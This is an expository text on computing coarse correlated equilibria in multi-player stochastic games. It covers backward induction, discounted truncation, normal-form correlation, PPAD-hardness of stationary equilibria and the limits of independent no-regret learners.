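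When a plan uses a common seed, a player can sometimes gain by deviating to a policy that remembers earlier steps. Foster and colleagues give an example with two steps, one state and two actions, 1 and 2. Player 1 receives 1/2 at the first step if player 2 plays 1, and another 1/2 at the second step if the two actions match. The seed makes player 2 play either 1 twice or 2 twice, with equal probability, while player 1 always plays 1. Player 2 always earns nothing, and so has no reason to deviate. Player 1 earns 1/2 on average. Every other Markov policy of player 1 also earns 1/2, because it matches player 2 at the second step only half the time. But player 1 can tell from the first reward what player 2 has just played, and can earn 3/4 by copying it at the second step. The plan is therefore an exact CCE if deviators have to use Markov policies, and has a gap of 1/4 if they don't. If player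 2 flipped a new coin at each step, the gap would be zero in both cases.

With a longer list of policies, a deviator can likewise watch the first few steps, work out roughly which policy the seed selected, and respond to that policy for the rest of the game.

This weakens the guarantee that Hedge gives when it treats every Markov policy as an action, because that guarantee covers only deviations to Markov policies. To cover history-dependent deviations too, Hedge would need an action for every history-dependent policy. In the earlier example with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, a player's last action alone can depend on $5.12\times10^{12}$ different histories of states and own actions. With all these policies as actions, Hedge's bound on the number of rounds rises from 3,466 to more than $10^{14}$. Foster and colleagues do not consider either notion of deviation definitively right, but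 they note that applied work commonly lets policies use history.

### At every state, or only on average

Write $\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}$ for the joint policy in which player $i$ acts alone according to $\pi_i'$ and the others follow their part of the plan. A joint policy $\pi$ is a perfect ε-CCE if

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every policy $\pi_i'$ and every state $s$. A non-perfect ε-CCE has to satisfy this only on average over the state in which the game starts. Every perfect ε-CCE is also a non-perfect one, but the converse can fail badly.

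One reason is that play rarely reaches some states, so a large mistake there hardly affects the average. Another reason, specific to coarse correlation, is that a player who opts out of the plan has to opt out of all of it. Suppose that on half of all days the two drivers meet at the crossing and follow the light, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. On the other days each driver is alone and has two routes, worth 0 and 0.4, and the plan sends both drivers down the worse one. A driver who opts out gains 0.4 on the days alone but loses 0.5 at the crossing, where a driver who ignores the light can do no better than always stop. On average the driver is 0.05 worse off, so the plan is an exact CCE from the start, even though it recommends the worse route half the time. As a perfect CCE it has a gap of 0.4.

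This kind of offset cannot occur in a Nash equilibrium. When players randomise independently, a deviator can take the better route on solitary days and behave as before at the crossing, without losing anything. Farina and colleagues stress that a deviator from a CCE cannot keep any value that came from correlation. Gains in one state can therefore be cancelled by losses in another. This makes the non-perfect notion weaker and also harder to analyse.

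### Backward induction

Nonstationary Markov CCEs are easy to compute by backward induction when the game has a finite horizon and the rewards and transition probabilities are known. At the last step, each state is an ordinary one-shot game. The method finds a CCE of each of these games and records each player's expected payoff. It then moves back one step, adds the expected payoff from the next state to the current rewards, and repeats.

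In symbols, set $V_{i,H+1}(s)=0$ for every player and state. For $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, give player $i$ the payoff

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s')$$

for joint action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ be a δ-CCE of the one-shot game with these payoffs, and let $V_{i,h}(s)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff under it.

The errors of the separate games add up at worst linearly. Let $V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)$ be the most that player $i$ could earn from state $s$ at step $h$ by abandoning the plan while the others follow it. The claim is that

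$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)\;\le\;V_{i,h}(s)+(H-h+1)\,\delta .$$

After the last step both values are zero, so the claim holds there. Suppose it holds at step $h+1$. Because the others make a fresh draw from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$, a deviator at step $h$ chooses one action $a_i'$ against the distribution of $a_{-i}$ and then continues as well as possible. This gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)&=\max_{a_i'}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[r_i(s,a_i',a_{-i})+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_i',a_{-i})\,V^{\dagger}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big]\\
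&\le\max_{a_i'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{i,h}(s,a_i',a_{-i})\big]+(H-h)\,\delta\\
&\le V_{i,h}(s)+\delta+(H-h)\,\delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the claim for step $h+1$, and the third uses the fact that $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ is a δ-CCE. At the first step the total error is $H\delta$, so solving each one-shot game to within $\varepsilon/H$ gives an ε-CCE of the whole game.

The proof establishes more than the definition requires. The bound holds at every state, so the equilibrium is perfect. It covers players who use history when deviating, because history contains no information about the next draw. It also holds at every step, so a player who has followed the plan for a while can gain at most ε by leaving it, as long as they decide before seeing the recommendation for that step.

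Backward induction finds a CCE, but not necessarily a good one, even if it chooses the CCE with the highest total payoff in each state. Suppose player 1 can either end the game, with payoffs of 0 for player 1 and 10 for player 2, or take an immediate payoff of 1 and move to a state with two equilibria, one worth 1 to each player and the other worth −2 to each. If the players would play the bad equilibrium in that state, moving on would give player 1 a payoff of −1, so player 1 ends the game and the total payoff is 10. If they would play the good one, player 1 moves on and gets 2, but the total is only 3.

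### What it costs

A linear program for one state has a variable for every joint action. With ten players and ten actions each, that is $10^{10}$ variables at every state and step, though only 100 inequalities describe the possible deviations. At eight bytes a number, the solution for a single state would take up 80 gigabytes. This still counts as polynomial time, because the reward table in the input also has an entry for each joint action.

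Hedge can replace the linear program if the players can look up or sample individual rewards. Suppose there are ten steps, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target is ε = 0.1. Each one-shot game then needs an error of at most 0.01, which Hedge's bound guarantees after 11,513 rounds. Storing the mixture takes 100 numbers per round, or about 1.15 million numbers for each state and step instead of ten billion. To follow the plan, the players need a new shared random number at every step to pick which of the 11,513 rounds to draw from.

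All of this assumes that somebody knows the game's rewards and transitions. Players who have to learn them by playing must first reach the states they want to learn about.

### Cutting off a discounted game

A discounted game has no last step from which to start, but its distant future hardly matters. The usual convention multiplies values by $1-\gamma$, so that they stay on the same scale as the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first $H$ steps is then worth at most $\gamma^H\le e^{-(1-\gamma)H}$. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore cut the game off after

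$$H=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, at a cost of at most ε. The players run backward induction on those steps and may do anything afterwards, such as picking actions at random.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 461 steps, so the players need 461 policy tables, whereas a stationary policy needs one. This assumes values are normalised by the factor $1-\gamma$. Without that factor, values in this game run up to 100, and an error of 0.01 on the normalised scale becomes an error of 1. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 922 steps.

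A computer can handle this many tables, but the resulting plan may prescribe different behavior in the same state at steps 200 and 201, even though the remaining game is the same. The tables need not converge as the horizon grows, because a one-shot game can have many CCEs and backward induction may pick a different one at each step. Requiring a single table for all steps makes the problem PPAD-hard.

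### Seeing the whole policy in advance

In a CCE, a player who deviates does so before hearing any recommendation, so it doesn't matter whether the mediator reveals the plan one step at a time or all at once. The timing matters once players can react to what they hear. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a complete policy for every player before the game, each player reads all of their own, and nobody then wants to change any part of it. This is Aumann's CE applied to the huge one-shot game whose actions are policies. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before departure and no further guidance after that.

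Backward induction does not produce such an equilibrium, even if it uses a CE in every state. In their example, player 1 first chooses between an outside option worth 5/4 and a game of Bach or Stravinsky. In that game, both players want to attend the same concert but have different favourites. If they both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, each gets 0.

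Flipping a coin between the two concerts is a CE of the second stage and gives each player 3/2 on average. Since 3/2 is more than 5/4, player 1 enters under backward induction. The plan is a CCE with a gap of −1/4, because a player 1 who rejects the plan can either stay out and take 5/4 or enter and earn at most 1 by always choosing Bach. The plan also remains an equilibrium if the mediator reveals the coin flip only after player 1 has entered, because going to the other concert alone is then worth nothing.

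But suppose player 1 reads the whole policy beforehand. Half the time the policy is "enter, then Stravinsky", which is worth only 1 to player 1, who does better by taking the outside option. Knowing the second-stage recommendation in advance helps player 1 choose in the first stage.

A constant-expectation correlated equilibrium avoids this problem because a player who obeys expects the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends, so the recommendation reveals nothing about that payoff. The coin flip between concerts does not qualify, since player 1 expects 2 after one recommendation and 1 after the other. It would qualify if both concerts were worth 1 to both players. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, because all the actions a player uses in it give the same expected payoff.

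The algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues uses backward induction and computes this stricter equilibrium at every state. At each state, it goes through combinations of target payoffs $\ell_i$, one for each player, on a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/H$. For each combination, it solves a linear program to look for a CE in which every recommendation gives player $i$ an expected payoff between $\ell_i$ and $\ell_i+\varepsilon/H$. Some combination must work, because the one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm then uses those targets as the state's values when it solves the previous step.

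After the mediator has treated every state, it draws the recommendations for different states and steps independently. A player who sees their whole recommended policy therefore learns nothing about the others' actions in a state beyond what they can infer from the recommendation for that state, and that recommendation barely changes the player's expected payoff. The errors add up as in ordinary backward induction. The result is an ε-approximate normal-form correlated equilibrium, and this holds even when deviating players use both the history and their full policy.

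With $n$ players, the running time is $S\,(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, up to a factor for the length of the numbers in the input. For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in all the other parameters, including $1/\varepsilon$, whereas earlier general methods were polynomial only for a fixed $\varepsilon$. But the bound grows exponentially with $n$. With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has 101 values per player, so each state could need up to 10,201 linear programs with two players and about $10^{20}$ with ten.

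If the mediator must draw recommendations independently across states, some such drawback is hard to avoid, because finding an ε-approximate normal-form correlated equilibrium is then PPAD-hard even in games with two steps. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for games with many players, each with two actions, when ε is of order $1/n$, and for three-player games when ε is exponentially small.

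The proof adds a tester to an arbitrary one-shot game. One of the original players, selected at random, first plays matching pennies against the tester. If that player shows tails, play ends, and if they show heads, the original game follows. The tester's incentives keep the selected player close to indifferent between heads and tails. Even a small hint about whether the original game will go well or badly would then change that choice, so the recommendations for that game must reveal almost nothing about its payoffs. They must therefore form a nearly constant-expectation CE, which is PPAD-hard to find in the cases above. It is an open question whether a mediator could avoid this difficulty by correlating recommendations across states.

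### Finding the best equilibrium of a game tree

Much of the work on the timing of recommendations concerns extensive-form games, which describe play as a tree of successive moves. The tree can include chance moves, such as the deal in poker, and players may be unable to tell some positions apart. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, defined the CCE of such a game as a CCE over complete plans of play. Every normal-form correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which players receive sealed envelopes and open each one only when they reach the corresponding decision. The plan for Bach or Stravinsky works with sealed envelopes but fails if players can read every recommendation at the start. Every extensive-form correlated equilibrium is also a CCE.

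Celli and colleagues also state that every CCE is an equilibrium of another kind, which treats each decision of a player as the choice of a separate agent. This cannot be true in general. In a one-shot game each player makes only one decision, so the agent version is the same as the CE, and some CCEs are not CEs.

The best CCE can have a total payoff that exceeds the best CE's by any amount. For any $k>1$, there is a two-player game in which the best CCE has a total payoff of $(k+1)/2$ and the best CE has at most 1. Celli and colleagues show that a CCE with the highest total payoff can be found in polynomial time in two-player game trees without chance moves. By contrast, finding the best normal-form correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

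Their algorithm starts from a linear program with a variable for every pair of complete plans. The number of pairs is exponential in the size of the tree, but the number of constraints is not, because a deviator's options can be described compactly in terms of sequences of moves. Such a program can be solved in polynomial time if there is a fast way to find a pair of plans worth adding to the current solution. Without chance moves, two complete plans always lead to exactly one end of the tree, so the algorithm can go through the ends one by one. Fixing an end also fixes the joint part of the payoff, so the algorithm can then search for each player's plan separately.

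A chance move breaks this separation, since the same two plans may now lead to several ends. With chance moves, or with three or more players, finding the best CCE is NP-hard. The proof uses a construction by von Stengel and Forges that turns a logical formula into a game. In this game, chance picks one clause of the formula, player 1 sees the clause and names one of its variables, and player 2 sees only the variable and declares it true or false. Both earn 1 if the declaration makes the clause true. Player 2's complete plan is an assignment of truth values, so the players can reach a total of 2 every time only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Any pair of plans that does this is a CCE, because nobody can earn more than 1.

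For normal-form correlated equilibria of game trees, the gap in difficulty between finding any equilibrium and finding a good one is even larger. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact equilibrium of this kind is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, for any number of players. Their method computes a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces it to a short list of joint plans, and then solves a linear program for probabilities on those plans that give an exact correlated equilibrium. Cheval and colleagues also report a proof by Horn that deciding whether some equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

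It is less clear whether finding any equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Cheval and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness for two-player game trees only when the list of joint plans must be shorter than roughly the square of the game's size. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves hardness for another broad class of games under a similar limit.

These results do not carry over directly to stochastic games. A ten-step game with two players and two actions each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of joint actions, so its game tree has at least that many leaves. If the game has ten states, a nonstationary Markov policy needs only 100 entries, one for each state and step. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore take time exponential in the horizon. The hardness proof for the best CCE does not carry over either, because it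 relies on player 2 not knowing which clause chance has picked, whereas all players in a stochastic game see the current state.

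## Why a time-independent equilibrium is hard to compute

A stationary policy is the most convenient form for a CCE of a discounted game. It needs only one table of action probabilities, and players can follow it without tracking the time step. Every discounted Markov decision process has an optimal stationary policy, so a single decision-maker loses nothing by considering only stationary policies. With several players, a stationary CCE still exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

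### Backward induction that never settles

An obvious approach is value iteration, which repeats backward induction until the tables stop changing. It starts from a guess at every player's value in every state, solves the resulting one-shot game in each state, and uses the payoffs from those solutions as the next guess.

Value iteration works with one player and in two-player zero-sum games because its update is a contraction. If two guesses of the state values differ by at most δ, the payoffs of the one-shot games built from them differ by at most γδ, and so do the values of those games. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds cut the error at least a thousandfold.

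The argument fails for CCEs because a one-shot game can have many of them, with different payoffs, and the algorithm has to choose one. Suppose it always chooses the one with the highest total payoff, and one of the states is the game of Bach or Stravinsky, where the players' payoffs total 3 at either concert. If player 2's payoff from Stravinsky falls by 0.01, the algorithm picks Bach and player 1 gets 2. If it rises by 0.01 instead, the algorithm picks Stravinsky and player 1 gets 1. A difference of 0.02 in one payoff therefore changes player 1's value by 1, and the next round carries that change to other states.

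Greenwald and Hall tried this approach in 2003 with correlated Q-learning. The algorithm estimates a Q-value for every player, state and joint action. This is the player's expected total reward if the players take that joint action in that state and follow the current policy afterwards. In each state, the algorithm computes a correlated equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the Q-values, then uses the equilibrium payoffs to update the estimates. A fixed rule picks one equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff or the one that is best for the worst-off player. In *Correlated Q-Learning* (2005), Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich report that the method learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of test games, but they prove convergence only for certain variants, in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same interests.

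Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, then showed that no selection rule could rescue the method in general. Their counterexample has two states, a discount factor of 3/4 and one player moving in each state:

| State | Who moves | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
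| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep too, and player 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

Value iteration that starts from zero never reaches the stationary equilibrium. From the second round on, the choices of players 1 and 2 repeat every five rounds: (send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send), (keep, keep), (keep, keep). Player 1's value from state 1 eventually cycles between about 5.19 and 6.82, although it is 4 in the stationary equilibrium. A rule for selecting among equilibria cannot help, because only one player moves in each state and the algorithm picks that player's better action.

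Even exact Q-values would not be enough to find the stationary equilibrium. In that equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1, so player 1's own Q-values don't determine how often to send. Player 1 must send with the probability that makes player 2 indifferent. If player 2 gets an extra 0.25 whenever player 1 keeps or player 2 sends, player 1 sends with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3 in the new equilibrium, yet every Q-value of both players stays the same. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium, so no algorithm can recover the equilibrium from the Q-values alone. They note that keeping the state values as well might solve the problem.

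Zinkevich and colleagues proposed accepting the cycle as a solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies, and no player gains by deviating at any point. In the example, they play the five pairs of choices in the reverse of the order in which value iteration found them. This nonstationary Markov equilibrium needs only five tables, though the players need a clock to track their place in the cycle. Because values are bounded, value iteration in any game eventually comes close to repeating itself, which gives an approximate cyclic equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues left open how many rounds that takes and how long the cycle can be.

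### The 2022 hardness theorem

Value iteration fails, and no other algorithm is likely to be efficient. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant ε > 0, computing a stationary perfect ε-CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. The problem remains hard when the players take turns, so that in each state only one player's action affects the rewards and the next state.

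Turn-taking removes the advantage that CCEs have over Nash equilibria, even though it seems to make a game easier. In any stationary CCE of a turn-taking game, the players can instead randomise independently, keeping the same action probabilities in every state. Only one player's action matters in each state, so this changes neither anyone's expected reward nor the reward from any deviation. The new policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium with the same error. This equilibrium collapse also occurs in some other games, such as certain zero-sum games on networks. It relies on the players making a fresh draw at every visit, because with a common seed they could still coordinate what they do in different states.

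It was therefore enough to prove that stationary Nash equilibria of turn-taking games are hard to find. The difficulty comes from requiring players to use the same policy at every step. By contrast, a one-shot game in which only one player's action matters is trivial. With a finite horizon, backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium of a turn-taking game in polynomial time, because the player who moves at each state only has to pick their best action.

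### From circuits to games

The proof starts from a generalised circuit. Its nodes hold numbers between 0 and 1, and each gate sets the value of one node from the values of others. The gates can set a node to 0 or 1, take a weighted sum of two nodes (cut off at 0 and 1), or compare two nodes. The circuit may contain loops, so one cannot compute the values in order. For instance, a gate that sets $x$ to $1-x$ forces $x$ to be 1/2. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent assignment, but Rubinstein proved that finding one is PPAD-hard even if every gate may be off by some small constant.

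Daskalakis and colleagues turn each node into a state where a player, V, chooses action 0 or 1. The node's value is the probability that V chooses 1. Most gates also have a helper state where the second player, W, moves. The rewards must then ensure that the probabilities satisfy the gates in every equilibrium.

Consider a gate that should set node $c$ to the average of nodes $a$ and $b$:

- At $c$, action 1 ends the game, and action 0 leads to the helper state.
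- At the helper state, W's action 1 leads to $c$. Action 0 leads to $a$ or $b$ with probability one half each.
- W earns a fixed reward whenever V plays 1 at $a$, $b$ or $c$.
- V earns a reward at the helper state if W plays 1 there, and loses the same amount if W plays 0.

If V plays 1 at $c$ more often than the average frequency of 1 at $a$ and $b$, W does better by going to $c$. V then profits from reaching the helper state and so should play 0 at $c$, which contradicts the assumption. If V plays 1 at $c$ less often than that average, W goes to $a$ or $b$. V would then lose by reaching the helper state and so should always play 1 at $c$, which is again a contradiction. The only stable probability is therefore the average. The comparison gate works similarly. W moves to whichever input is more likely to be 1, and V's reward at the helper state depends on which input W chose.

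The gates also have to work when they are connected. A player at one gate might care about rewards several gates away, and the gate could then stop working as intended. To prevent this, Daskalakis and colleagues first use a very small discount factor, so that rewards more than one step ahead hardly matter. They then raise the discount factor to 1/2 and add a chance of the game ending at each step, which keeps later rewards as unimportant as before.

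Another problem is that W may need different rewards at the same node for different gates. With five players, different players could own the conflicting helper states. With only two, the proof inserts a chain of extra gates that copies the value to another node, where W's rewards can be different. The chain compares the value with a series of thresholds and averages the results. If the value is 0.6 and there are ten evenly spaced thresholds, about six of the ten comparisons return 1, so the average of all ten is about 0.6.

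Under these steps, a circuit error of $\varepsilon_0$ corresponds to a much smaller equilibrium error, of order $\varepsilon_0^{16}$. For $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, this is $10^{-32}$ times a constant. The theorem's error is constant only in the sense that it doesn't shrink as the game grows.

### Errors at every state and errors on average

The result for perfect CCEs relies only on the usual unproved assumption that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues have two results for non-perfect CCEs, which limit a player's gain from deviating only on average over the starting state.

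If the allowed error is $c/S$, where $c$ is a constant and $S$ is the number of states, the problem is PPAD-hard without further assumptions. When the game starts in a random state, an average error of $c/S$ means the states' errors sum to at most $c$. In a Nash equilibrium every state's error is nonnegative, so none exceeds $c$, and the equilibrium is perfect with constant error $c$.

If the allowed average error is a constant, a small share of the states can have large errors, and the gates at those states may fail. The proof then needs the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture that it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates. The conjecture is named after the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP-hard problems. It was still open in July 2026, when Farina and colleagues relied on a version of it.

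Hardness of computation also rules out efficient learning, since players who must discover the rules of the game cannot do better than an algorithm that is given them. The 2022 paper's learning algorithm, SPoCMAR, is therefore designed to find a CCE that may depend on the step number.

*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) independently proved a similar theorem for turn-taking games with many players. It holds even if each player controls a single state and has non-zero rewards in at most four states. The proof connects the gates with long paths of dummy states, so that discounting shrinks the influence of distant gates and keeps them from interfering with each other. This works for any fixed discount factor from 1/2 up to 1.

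Jin and colleagues also proved that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is in PPAD if the error and $1-\gamma$ are not too small. They gave their own proof because they could not verify a step in the earlier one in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Since every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, finding a stationary CCE is in PPAD too. In the worst case, it is therefore exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

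### One player controls every transition

These proofs only use games in which CCEs and Nash equilibria coincide, so they leave open whether a stationary CCE is easy to find when correlation makes a difference. Farina and colleagues studied this question in single-controller games, where both players affect the rewards but only one of them, the controller, affects the next state. CCEs and Nash equilibria need not coincide in these games. When they do, a known learning method finds a stationary Nash equilibrium efficiently, so the hard cases must be games in which they differ.

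They proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard:

| Kind of stationary CCE | Turn-taking games (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Single-controller games (Farina and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Hard at a constant error | Hard at any error below 1/65,536 |
| Non-perfect, no conjecture | Hard at an error of order $1/S$ | Hard at an error of order $1/S^2$ |
| Non-perfect, assuming PCP for PPAD | Hard at a constant error | Hard at a constant error |

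Both columns hold with two players. The value 1/65,536 is for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 1/16. Adding a chance of staying in the same state extends the result to larger discount factors. Both players must be able to affect the rewards. If the controller affects only the transitions and the other player only the rewards, one can first choose the other player's actions state by state and then solve a Markov decision process for the controller.

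The proof again starts from a circuit, but its nodes hold 0, 1 or "undecided". In each node's state, both players choose 0 or 1. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 if the other player chooses 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the controller chooses 1, and $p$ the probability that the other player does. The node counts as 0 if $p \le 1/4$, as 1 if $p \ge 3/4$, and as undecided in between.

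The controller-forcing gadget makes the controller carry out the gate's logic. Take a gate that should set node $v$ to the opposite of node $u$. In $v$'s state, the controller's action 0 leads to $u$'s state, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. If $u$ is 0, the other player rarely plays 1 there, so $u$'s state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller, who prefers the final state and action 1. If $u$ is 1, its state is worth at least 45/64, and the controller prefers action 0. A difference of 1/256 in the value of the next state is enough to force the controller's choice almost completely. If the controller still played the worse action with a probability above 1/16, switching to the better one would gain more than

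$$\frac1{16}\times\frac1{16}\times\frac1{256}=\frac1{65{,}536},$$

where one factor of 1/16 is the discount factor.

The copy gadget then passes the controller's choice on to the other player. Suppose $q \ge 15/16$ but $p \le 3/4$. Even if the plan correlates the two actions as well as possible, the other player could raise the probability of matching by at least 1/8 by always playing 1, for an immediate normalised gain of at least $15/128$. Opting out also forfeits any coordination in later states, but discounting limits that loss to 1/16, or 8/128. The net gain is therefore at least 7/128, far more than the equilibrium allows, so $p$ must exceed 3/4.

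Neither gadget requires the players to randomise independently. Farina and colleagues give a small example with an exact perfect CCE in which, at one state, both players choose 0 with probability 4/5 and otherwise both choose 1, so they always match. If they randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time, and one of them could raise this to 80% by always choosing 0.

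The non-perfect case is harder because the plan could offset failed copying in some states with valuable coordination in others. The proof therefore gives the controller a tiny bonus for not matching. If coordination is offsetting copying errors, the controller can collect more of the bonus by randomising independently, so it has a reason to reject the plan.

### Why duality doesn't help

Hart and Schmeidler proved, without a fixed-point theorem, that one-shot games have correlated equilibria. They set up a zero-sum game between a player who chooses the plan and an opponent who looks for a profitable deviation. The gain from a deviation is linear in the plan, so the minimax theorem applies.

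Farina and colleagues explain why one way of extending the idea to single-controller games fails, even though only one player's deviations can change the course of these games. The approach has the controller and the mediator choose the plan together, with the deviator as their opponent, and tries to solve this contest by Shapley's method for zero-sum stochastic games. It fails because the constraints link different states, which Shapley's method doesn't allow, and because the problem has extra solutions that are not CCEs.

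The hardness theorem suggests that no proof based on a well-behaved contraction will work. Such a proof would put the problem in PLS, the class of problems solvable by making local improvements until none is left. Since the problem is PPAD-hard, PLS would then contain all of PPAD, which would be a major surprise.

### The same games with a common seed

If the players may use a common seed to pick whole policies before play begins, no-regret learning finds a CCE of single-controller games efficiently. They don't need a separate weight for every policy, as Hedge would. The controller chooses how much discounted time to spend on each state and action,

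$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr[s_t=s,\;a_t=a],$$

which takes only 200 numbers with 100 states and two actions. The controller's expected reward is linear in these numbers, and the constraints on them are linear too. The other player cannot affect $d$, and their reward is linear in their own action probabilities. Both players can therefore use standard no-regret methods for linear payoffs.

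The resulting plan is a common-seed mixture of stationary policies, not a stationary Markov policy, so it doesn't contradict the hardness theorem. If the players had to draw afresh from one fixed table at every visit to a state, finding the plan would be PPAD-hard. As with Hedge over Markov policies, the guarantee doesn't cover players who deviate based on what happened in earlier steps.

### What the theorems leave open about typical games

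Finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every game. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how many games are hard. The proofs use games that encode circuits and have carefully chosen rewards, and there is no particular reason to expect a pricing game or a fishery to resemble them.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested value iteration on turn-taking games with two to five states, randomly drawn deterministic transitions, random rewards between 0 and 99, and a discount factor of 0.75. They generated 1,000 games for each combination of the number of states and the number of actions. In 48% of the games where value iteration failed to converge to a stationary equilibrium, no deterministic stationary equilibrium existed. In the other 52%, one existed but value iteration didn't find it, so a failure of value iteration doesn't show that a game is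 hard.

When both players moved at once, value iteration converged less often as the number of states grew. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight versions of the algorithm reached a stationary equilibrium. The version that maximises total payoff still found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of the games. These games are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about games with thousands of states.

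Jin and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for approximate stationary equilibria in two kinds of turn-taking games. In the first, the number of states is fixed. In the second, each player gets rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and those rewards are either never negative or never positive. The two hardness proofs for two-player games also do not rule out an efficient algorithm for an error of 0.01, which is about 655 times the largest error that the single-controller proof covers for perfect CCEs.

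## Why independent learners cannot efficiently reach equilibrium

Backward induction finds a nonstationary Markov CCE in polynomial time, but it is a central computation that uses the full description of the game, and the players need new shared random numbers at every step to follow the result. In a one-shot game, each player can run Hedge alone, without central computation or shared random numbers, and their average play is an approximate CCE. In a stochastic game, unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient algorithms, no efficient method can do the same for independent learners, who do not communicate, share random numbers or see one another's policies.

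### Changing rewards and changing transitions

Suppose the players repeat a game with $H$ steps over many episodes, each of which is one complete play of the game. If the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}^t$ in episode $t$, player $i$ faces a single-player decision process with transition probabilities

$$P_i^t(s'\mid s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}^t(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

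and with rewards averaged in the same way. Both change from one episode to the next as the others learn.

If only the rewards changed between episodes, a player who learns the value of every action after each episode could run Hedge separately in every state. This method fails when the transitions also change. Suppose player 1 first goes left or right, and player 2 alternates between two policies. In odd episodes, left leads to a state $s$ and right leads to a safe state with reward 1/2. In even episodes, the two directions are swapped. At $s$, action 1 gives reward 1 in odd episodes and 0 in even episodes, and action 2 does the reverse.

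If player 1 makes every choice by flipping a coin, they earn 1/2 on average. They seem to have no regret at either choice, because both actions at $s$ and both directions at the start would also have earned 1/2 on average. But always going left and then picking action 1 earns 1 in odd episodes and 1/2 in even ones, an average of 3/4.

In general, player $i$'s regret against a fixed Markov policy $\mu$ is

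$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} d_h^{t}(s)\,\big[Q_h^t(s,\mu)-Q_h^t(s,\pi_i^t)\big].$$

Here $d_h^t(s)$ is the probability that a player using $\mu$ would reach state $s$ at step $h$ of episode $t$. The bracket is the gain from following $\mu$ at that step and returning to $\pi_i^t$ afterwards. Hedge keeps the sum of these gains over episodes small when every episode has the same weight, but here episode $t$ has weight $d_h^t(s)$. In the example, a player who goes left reaches $s$ only in odd episodes, so even episodes have weight zero. The weights depend on the other players' changing policies, which the learner does not know.

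### Regret against an adversary

Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, proved that learning with low regret is NP-hard when an adversary chooses new rewards and transitions for every episode, even if each episode has only three steps. Regret is measured against the best policy that may depend on the state and step. Unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, a learner that spends polynomial time on each episode cannot keep its regret over $T$ episodes below $T^{1-\delta}$ times a polynomial in the number of states, for any $\delta>0$. The result needs a fourth step if the adversary cannot choose the starting state.

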